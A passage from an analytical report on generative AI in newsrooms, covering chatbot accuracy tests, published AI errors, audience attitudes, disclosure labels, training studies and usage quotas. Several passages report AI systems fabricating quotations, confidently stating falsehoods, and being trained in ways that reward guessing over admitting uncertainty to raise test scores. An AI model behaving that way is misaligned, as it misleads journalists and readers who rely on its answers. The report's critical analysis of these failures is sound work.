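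Some chatbots also answered the same question correctly on one day and incorrectly on another. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots gave that date on some days and 2022 on others. A newsroom's own trials are therefore less reliable than they seem, because an editor who tries a question only once might approve a tool that gets it wrong on other days.

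Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, reported worse results. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. But Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so some of the errors could be the grader's. Full Fact's marking by hand is more trustworthy, though it covered only 22 questions.

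Several testers have complained that chatbots sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, considers this the real problem, according to TRT Haber. Chatbots also rarely refuse to answer. In the broadcasters' 2025 test, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions.

The way companies train and test their models may encourage this. OpenAI researchers quoted by EBU argue that current methods reward models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty, since guessing improves their test scores. A newsroom would usually prefer a model to admit uncertainty, because the reporter can then look elsewhere, whereas a wrong guess can end up in print.

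One precaution is to limit what a model draws on. ChatEurope, a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of their articles and links to its sources. The team first used the fastest model available, which left out details from the articles, then switched to a slower, more capable one. ChatEurope (2026) reports in a press release that quality improved markedly. This is the team's judgement of its own product, but it fits the general pattern. The chatbot still does worse on vague questions, where it tends to pick articles from the wrong period.

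### Checking claims and pictures

Verification is harder, because the model has to judge whether a claim is true while people are spreading a false version. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR used 30 questions it had written with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The questions were based on falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time.

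NPR also put the questions to search engines, which few other testers have done. A search failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, and an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots did better than the search engines by this measure, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers had included useful context and links. Still, reporters who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead, so a chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with a search engine's.

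In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. NPR's later test had a better result, but it used different questions and scoring, so comparing the two doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

Full Fact got less encouraging results when it tested chatbots on claims it was still investigating. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and video. Grok identified footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT matched the same video to a Tel Aviv apartment fire in 2024. Full Fact doesn't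 say how many answers it collected, so the error rate can't be calculated.

In some cases the chatbots corrected themselves days later, often by citing Full Fact's article. They seem better at finding a published debunking than at producing the first one. If that holds generally, chatbots are useful to readers checking a week-old rumour, but much less useful to journalists who have to check a rumour the day it appears.

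### Mistakes that reached readers

Published failures probably influence newsroom opinion more than any benchmark does. The Associated Press article on WTOP mentions three failures that journalists often bring up, and different people were at fault in each.

Bloomberg issued several corrections to AI-generated news summaries. The tool made the mistakes, and nobody caught them in editing. This case is the most relevant to a newsroom considering automatic summaries, because the software was doing the job Bloomberg had given it.

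An AI tool fabricated quotations that ended up in an article on the technology site Ars Technica. Evidently, neither the person using the tool nor the editors checked the quotations against what the source had said or written. The site also broke its own rule about telling readers when it uses AI, which was a human failure.

Business Insider and Wired removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance writer who did not exist. If AI wrote the articles, as seems likely, it did what its user wanted. The user deceived the editors, who failed to verify the writer's identity. Phoning the author and a few of the people in the stories might have helped, but a ban on AI for staff wouldn't have, because the copy came from outside.

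People could have prevented all three failures, so supporters of AI can fairly say that newsrooms need better checking more than they need to avoid the tools. Sceptics can reply that newsrooms had already promised to check. Managers elsewhere already report that checking exhausts their staff, and a tool that produces text quickly gives them more to check.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is Press Gazette's running list of such mistakes, with cases from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times. The list is useful for learning how things go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because nobody publishes a list of the AI-assisted articles that turned out fine or of the quotations that reporters invented without AI.

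### What readers accept

*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), written for the Reuters Institute, is the most recent large survey of audiences. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September. It filled quotas for age, education and other characteristics instead of selecting people at random, so the researchers ignore differences of two points or less.

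People use AI far more readily than they accept it in journalism. In the six countries that the researchers have followed since 2024, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% two years earlier. The nine-country figures for how comfortable people are with different ways of making news appear in ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article on a Portuguese news site:

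| Who makes the news | Very or somewhat comfortable |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 19% |
| Mostly a journalist, with some help from AI | 45% |
| A journalist alone | 67% |

Human oversight adds only seven points to the figure for AI alone. It is publishers' main safeguard, but it doesn't seem to reassure readers much. Readers care more about whether a journalist did most of the work.

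The gap between 45% and 67% is harder to interpret, because respondents may have taken "some help" to mean anything from a spelling check to half a draft. Also, some people who don't say they are comfortable will have no strong view rather than being opposed.

Among people who trust the news, 58% were comfortable with a journalist using some AI help, compared with 31% of those who distrust it. A publisher with loyal readers may therefore have more freedom to use AI than one whose readers already doubt it, though it also has more trust to lose. Younger people were more open to news made entirely by AI (22% of those aged 18 to 24, against 7% of those over 55), but 68% of each group were comfortable with news made by journalists alone.

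People who ask a chatbot for information every week may still have reason to object when a newspaper uses one. Most of them aren't using AI for news. In the six countries, only 9% had done so in the past week. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of those who used AI for news in the nine countries trusted the answers. Yet only 21% of AI users gave more reliable information as a reason for using it, while 64% chose speed and ease. Someone who accepts a quick, possibly faulty answer from a free chatbot may reasonably expect more from a newspaper they pay for.

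Other surveys also show distrust. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 56% of adults said they trusted an AI-written news story less than one written by a person. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, 20% of the public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news chatbots provide. As with journalists, it is unclear whether using AI increases trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

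These answers are all about AI in the abstract. A reader who tells a pollster that AI-written news makes them uncomfortable may still read an automated weather report without minding, or without knowing that it is automated. To learn how its own readers would behave, a publisher would have to look at cancellations and reading time after introducing an AI tool.

### Labels

A large majority of American consumers think newsrooms should tell the public when they use AI to write stories or edit photographs. But people trust stories less when newsrooms disclose this, Benjamin Toff, a journalism researcher at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an article on WTOP. In a study Toff conducted in 2025, 30% of participants didn't want journalists to use AI at all, and no wording on a label is likely to satisfy them.

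This gives publishers a reason not to disclose their AI use, and most of the American newspapers with suspected AI text didn't. But Simon and colleagues found that the public is pessimistic about how news media will use AI, mainly because people doubt that the media are honest about it. A newspaper that hides its AI use and then has to correct an invented quotation would confirm that suspicion.

A label can also mislead by being too broad. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter points out that journalists use AI at so many stages, from early research to publication, that disclosing every use may do readers a disservice. If the same notice appears on an article whose reporter used AI to transcribe an interview and on one that a chatbot drafted, readers can't tell the two apart, and the first reporter loses trust needlessly. Naming the task would be more informative, although it might still reduce trust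 somewhat.

Publishers may lose trust over AI mistakes they didn't make. BBC research cited by the EBU found that 42% of British adults would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, even if an outside assistant wrote it.

### AI copy compared with transcripts and searches

Journalists who don't want AI to write their articles have good evidence for their position. Chatbots still confidently make errors about current facts, newsrooms have published some of these errors, and few readers are comfortable with AI-written articles. The evidence is strongest for breaking news and direct quotations, where a small change in wording can be serious. It is weaker for fixed-format reports based on reliable data, such as weather or company earnings reports, which none of these tests covered.

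The tests are much weaker evidence against using AI for transcription, translation or searching documents, because they measured how well chatbots answer questions from the public, often by searching the open web. A reporter using a transcription tool can replay the recording and was usually present at the interview. The tool will get names and accents wrong, so reporters should still check every quotation against the audio before publishing, as they should with handwritten notes.

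Searching documents with AI carries a less visible risk, because nobody will know if the software misses an important page, whereas a reporter who opens a wrongly flagged page will see the mistake. News organisations have used AI to help sift through the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a collection too large for most newsrooms to read quickly. The risk is hardly a reason to go without the search, but a search that finds nothing isn't enough to report that the files contain nothing on a subject. Translation is more difficult, because reporters who need it usually can't check it themselves. For a quotation in a sensitive story, they would need someone who speaks the language.

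Readers appear to make a similar distinction. The Reuters Institute's audience survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, found that people preferred journalists to lead the work and were more comfortable with AI doing behind-the-scenes tasks such as editing and translation.

Better models could weaken the objection that AI-written copy is inaccurate, perhaps quite soon for routine subjects, but so far they have done little to change readers' minds. Although the models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, the share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed between 12% and 14% in the six countries with earlier data, while comfort with news made entirely by journalists rose from 58% to 64%. A publisher could therefore find that its AI articles are as accurate as its reporters' but that many of its readers still don't want them.

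## Whether training and a say in decisions change how journalists use AI

Lambertini and colleagues recommend specialised AI training, AI roles inside the newsroom and more say for journalists in choosing technology. Their evidence is correlations from their survey and, for training, an account of workshops at the publisher Bonnier News. No published trial appears to have offered any of the three to randomly chosen journalists and compared them with colleagues who went without. Stronger experiments in other occupations give some support to training and some reason for caution about usage quotas, but none tests what happens when staff help to choose the tools.

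### The study's correlations

Of the 105 leaders who said journalists were not involved in technology decisions, 32% had no confidence at all in their newsroom's tools, compared with 13% of the 228 who said journalists were involved. The gap is too large to be due to chance in small samples. The shares with high confidence were closer, at 9% and 16% respectively, and most leaders in both groups fell between no confidence and high confidence.

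Involving journalists could plausibly improve the AI tools themselves. Phoebe Connelly, a member of the study's advisory board, recalls that some of the technologists who built Ask The Post, an AI product at the Washington Post, had never heard of the inverted pyramid. A journalist on the team could have quickly explained this convention of putting the most important facts at the top of a story.

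But a well-run newsroom may both consult its reporters and buy good software, without the first causing the second. The same leader also answered both questions, and leaders who are pleased with their newsroom tend to rate everything about it highly, including how well it listens to staff. And because the question measured leaders' confidence, it can't show whether journalists who have a say in decisions use AI any differently.

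The survey's result for AI roles does concern use. Of 365 newsrooms, 22% had a person or team responsible for AI inside the editorial department, and 46% of those (about 37 of 80) reported both high AI literacy and high AI use. Only 118 of 365 leaders said that AI use was widespread in their newsroom. If these are the same 365 leaders, at most about 28% of the newsrooms without such a role can have had both high literacy and high use. Literacy and use were lowest in the 57% of newsrooms with no AI representation.

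Lambertini and colleagues conclude that having an AI advocate in the newsroom matters to adoption. It may, but a newsroom where half the staff already use AI has more reason to appoint an AI editor than one where nobody does. Richer newsrooms can also afford both the editor and better tools. The researchers knew how many staff each newsroom had, but they published no comparison of similar-sized newsrooms with and without AI roles. Another board member, Renée Kaplan, doubts that publishers have found the right roles yet, and says some organisations have 20 people on their AI teams.

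Many editorial staff at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet were cautious about AI, so it set up an embedded hub of eight journalists, developers and designers, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. The hub built tools and ran a masterclass called "How to Be a Prompt Queen", followed by workshops and individual guidance. Putting editorial staff in charge reportedly helped to build trust. Aftonbladet introduced the team, tools and training together, so nobody can tell which made the difference.

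The study's evidence on training is the least specific to AI. Of 417 newsrooms, 61% had no formal programme for new skills in general, though most of these apparently did offer some ad hoc training. Leaders rated, on a scale of one to five, how strongly they agreed that their newsroom had the skills to meet its goals. The average was 3.61 in newsrooms that treated training as part of their strategy and 2.71 in those with no structured training. For goals three years ahead, the gap narrowed from 0.90 to 0.35 points (3.07 against 2.72). Leaders who had paid for a training programme also had some reason to believe that it worked, which may have raised their ratings.

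Newsrooms differ in other ways that affect AI use. The Reuters Institute found that 43% of British business journalists use AI at least weekly, compared with 21% of lifestyle journalists. A financial newspaper would therefore probably report more AI use than a lifestyle magazine even if neither trained its staff.

The pattern is similar across countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which analyses a 2024 survey of European workers, finds that people in jobs suited to generative AI are more likely to use it in countries where workplace training of any kind is common. This is some evidence that training helps, but these countries may have other things in common, such as employers who can more easily spare staff from their work.

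### Bonnier News

Bonnier News is one of the largest media companies in the Nordic countries. It employs about 6,700 people, roughly 2,000 of them journalists, and owns the Swedish newspapers Dagens Nyheter and Expressen. The company built its own AI tools, including an editorial assistant called Amelie, a shared library of prompts called Promptoteket, and a tool for making AI agents. But many journalists had tried AI once, decided it couldn't do their job, and given up.

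Freja Sofia Kalderén, the development editor who kept hearing in the lift that AI "just hallucinates", helped design AI workshops for colleagues. Attendance was voluntary, and the organisers expected sceptics to stay away at first. The exercises were playful so that people could fail without embarrassment. People who enjoyed a workshop recommended it to others, and sceptics began to sign up out of curiosity. The workshops taught what AI is and what it can and cannot do. They spent little time on particular features because those might change within six months.

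Bonnier says it has trained more than 2,000 journalists. Average satisfaction with its AI platform rose from 2.4 before training to 4.1 afterwards, presumably out of five. Weekly users, monthly users and monthly sessions grew by between 30% and 62%, and the prompt library reached at least 800 prompts in ten months.

These are the company's own figures, and it had no comparison group. AI models were improving and their use was spreading at other publishers too, so some of this growth would probably have happened without any workshops. Kalderén says that use jumps after each round of training and that part of the increase lasts, which is slightly better evidence. Bonnier could make the evidence much more convincing by publishing monthly figures for the titles that had already held workshops and those still waiting. The user figures also cover employees in general, so they may include people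 in advertising.

The number trained is also puzzling. If Bonnier has about 2,000 journalists and has trained more than 2,000, nearly all of them attended, including the sceptics, which would be remarkable for a voluntary course. But the total may count repeat attendees twice or include staff who have since left. Bonnier also doesn't say how many of the sceptics, who matter most here, changed their minds.

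The satisfaction score has a similar problem. If only people who attended the training gave the second rating, it leaves out those who disliked AI too much to go. Some people may also have had other training before they gave the "before training" rating. The Google News Initiative's *Bonnier News launches GenAI tool in record time* describes workshops for another Bonnier tool, BonsAI, and credits the company's inclusive approach with high adoption.

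People can also like a tool but object to how the company made it, and better workshops wouldn't resolve that objection. *Bonnier tränar AI på frilansars texter*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Journalisten, reports a dispute over the more than 14 million articles, some by freelancers, that Bonnier has fed into a text AI. Bonnier says it is allowed to do this without paying the writers, while the journalists' union says the law is uncertain.

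Lambertini and colleagues conclude that optional training "can work better" than mandatory training. But Bonnier didn't try mandatory training, so its experience shows only that optional training can attract a lot of people.

Other publishers' success stories are no easier to interpret. Christian Broughton, the Independent's chief executive, said in October that editors who make full use of its AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't, according to Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. But the editors who use the tools most may be those whose work is best suited to AI, such as the ones overseeing AI summaries of existing articles. An investigations editor would look unproductive on almost any measure of output. At the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, where an AI desk turns reporters' notes into stories, the editor in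 charge told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained a day a week for reporting. Her comparison is fairer because it looks at the same newsroom before and after the change, but she is judging a project she runs.

### Training experiments in other occupations

A trial with law students gives the clearest support for training. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly divided 164 students into three groups for an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, another could use a language model, and the third could use the model and also received about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher, or about a third of a letter grade, than students who had access without training. Access without training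 did not improve results.

The training seems to have worked mainly by persuading more students to use the model, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference in use was roughly eight students. Unlike journalism, an exam also lasts only a few hours and is not published. Still, law is a reasonable comparison because both fields involve careful writing from sources, and an invented citation is about as embarrassing for a lawyer as an invented quotation is for a journalist.

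Information alone may have less effect on whether journalists use AI. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard ran an experiment within a large survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations. Journalists were among those surveyed, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*. Humlum and Vestergaard gave some participants expert assessments of what ChatGPT could do in their line of work. The assessments changed what participants believed about ChatGPT and whether they intended to use it, but had little effect on whether they used it. Workers said that employers' restrictions and the need for training often held them back.

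This experiment is the most direct test so far of the idea that resistance is "a framing problem". Better framing changed people's views, as the theory predicts, but barely changed their use of AI. The experiment dates from the early days of ChatGPT, and its result combines all 11 occupations, so journalists may have reacted differently. It also tested a single message, whereas Bonnier's workshops let people practise.

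The kind of training may matter too. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Microsoft researchers Farach, Cambon and colleagues studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In the first task, some pairs had to discuss a plan over a video call and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript, while other pairs worked however they liked. The pairs who had to follow this procedure produced fewer and worse documents. In the second task, people worked alone, and those taught to treat AI as a "thought partner" wrote better documents than those taught Copilot's features, but only at the top of the quality range.

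That would favour explaining what AI is, as Bonnier does, over prescribing how to use it. But the experiment is weak evidence, because everyone in the comparison group attended in the morning and everyone else in the afternoon. Many pairs had trouble connecting to the call, and only 37 of the 165 people the researchers could classify carried out the procedure as intended. An AI model graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length.

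A much larger trial may soon give a better answer. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) is a registered plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to get short AI training sessions, emails encouraging AI use, both, or neither. The team, which includes researchers from the bank BBVA and OpenAI, planned to pay special attention to "laggards" who have access to AI but don't use it. The trial's end date was 31 October, and it has no published results yet. Its main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools. This is easy to count, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in it, but it doesn't measure whether anyone's work improved.

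### When employers make AI use compulsory

Such counts can be misleading, as a Chinese medical-device company found. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the company's internal AI assistant, which about 5,000 office, sales and research staff could use from March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened those who repeatedly fell short with a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

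The order got more people to try the assistant, with another 31.2% using it for the first time in April and 9.1% in May. But by these figures, about 45% had never used it after two months under the order. Those who used it mostly aimed for the quota. Among active users, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, with a rush towards the end of each month. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

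After staff complained, headquarters lowered the quota to 100 in July. Some branches applied the change at once, others waited for clearer instructions, and 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year, so the researchers could compare branches under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota cut the number of queries by 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%, presumably because they spent less time making up queries.

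The branches did not change their quotas at random, and better-managed ones may have acted sooner. But sales had followed similar trends before the change, which makes better management a less likely explanation. The experiment compares a high quota with a lower one, so it can't show whether having no quota would have been better still. The first order applied to the whole company at once, so it has no comparison group.

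AI quotas can make journalists look more enthusiastic than they are. A reporter with a daily AI requirement, like those at one Danish company, could meet it by asking a chatbot for a synonym every afternoon. Similarly minimal use could satisfy the performance goals at Lee Enterprises. An editor who looked only at log-ins would mistake this use for an end to resistance.

Watching how people use AI can also put them off. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers sorted items into categories using AI recommendations. When they knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI, they relied on it 14% less, and their answers got worse. Press Gazette reports that the regional publisher Reach expects journalists to tell their managers which AI tools they have used. That is sensible when someone has to answer for errors, but some reporters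 may avoid a useful tool for fear of looking lazy. The logs of overruled AI suggestions that Sorrentino and colleagues propose could have a similar effect.

A newsroom can require training without requiring journalists to use AI. The Guardian requires its journalists to take training on AI and its limitations, according to *AI και το µέλλον των ειδήσεων*, a conference report in the Greek newspaper Χανιώτικα Νέα. Afterwards they can still decide that a tool is wrong for a particular story. Mandatory training also reaches the sceptics whom Bonnier's method leaves until last, and it helps those who are too busy to volunteer if it takes place during paid hours. It could also annoy them. Nobody seems to have compared mandatory training with Bonnier's method in a newsroom.

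### A trial that would settle the matter

Studies of journalists and AI tools have so far either involved very few people or addressed a different question. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed five student journalists who used an AI tool to make news videos for 14 weeks, and two professional television journalists for four. The researchers gave the students the kind of support an editor would, which most reporters learning a new tool don't get. In a larger trial at the Austrian publisher Styria, described in *AI in the Newsroom*, Brottrager et al. (2025) are randomly assigning readers to articles by journalists, by AI or by both. They are measuring clicks and reading time, not testing what changes journalists' behaviour.

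Journalists are willing to take part in randomised training experiments. Lara Marie Berger and colleagues made a seven-minute video on how to judge scientific studies and tested it on 260 German journalists, according to the news release *Improving scientific accuracy in journalism*. Those who watched it wrote correct headlines for 64% of the stories, compared with 36% for those who didn't. The video didn't cover AI, but a similar experiment on AI training would be cheap.

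Testing the effect of a say in decisions is harder, because a newsroom can't give half a desk a vote on which software the whole desk uses. The trial would have to assign entire newsrooms at random, which a regional chain with many small newspapers could do. Suppose the chain had 60 newsrooms of 15 journalists each, all with the same budget for AI tools. Fifteen newsrooms would get training in paid hours, fifteen would get a binding vote on which tools to adopt or reject, fifteen would get both, and fifteen would get neither. The newsrooms without AI training should get the same number of paid hours for another course. Otherwise, the trial might only show the effect of paid time away from regular work.

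The researchers would measure the effect of training by comparing the 30 newsrooms that had it with the 30 that didn't, with 450 journalists in each group. Colleagues influence each other, so 450 of them provide less information than 450 unconnected people. If the correlation between colleagues is 0.1, the usual correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + 14 × 0.1, or 2.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 188 people in each group. The trial would then have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in weekly AI use from 40% to 55%, but would probably miss a rise of five percentage points.

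The trial should last at least six months, with another check after a year, because in Kalderén's experience use jumps after training and then partly falls back. Six months is practical, since *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of that length with 7,137 workers across several industries.

The researchers should measure more than weekly use, given what happened at the medical-device company. A newsroom that voted to drop an unreliable tool might use AI less and still count as a success. Outside editors could check a sample of articles for errors without knowing which newsroom each came from. The researchers could also record how journalists spend their time, which tasks they use AI for, and whether their objections have changed. They would need to keep individual usage logs away from managers.

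The chain would also have to make the same promise about jobs to all 60 newsrooms for the length of the trial. Otherwise, a rumour of layoffs in a few of them could outweigh any effect of the training.

A publisher already planning to introduce a tool could run a simpler version at almost no cost by randomly choosing which newsrooms get the training first. If McClatchy had randomly chosen which newspapers got its Content Scaling Agent first, and offered half of them a say in how the tool handled bylines, it would now know whether that reduces resistance.
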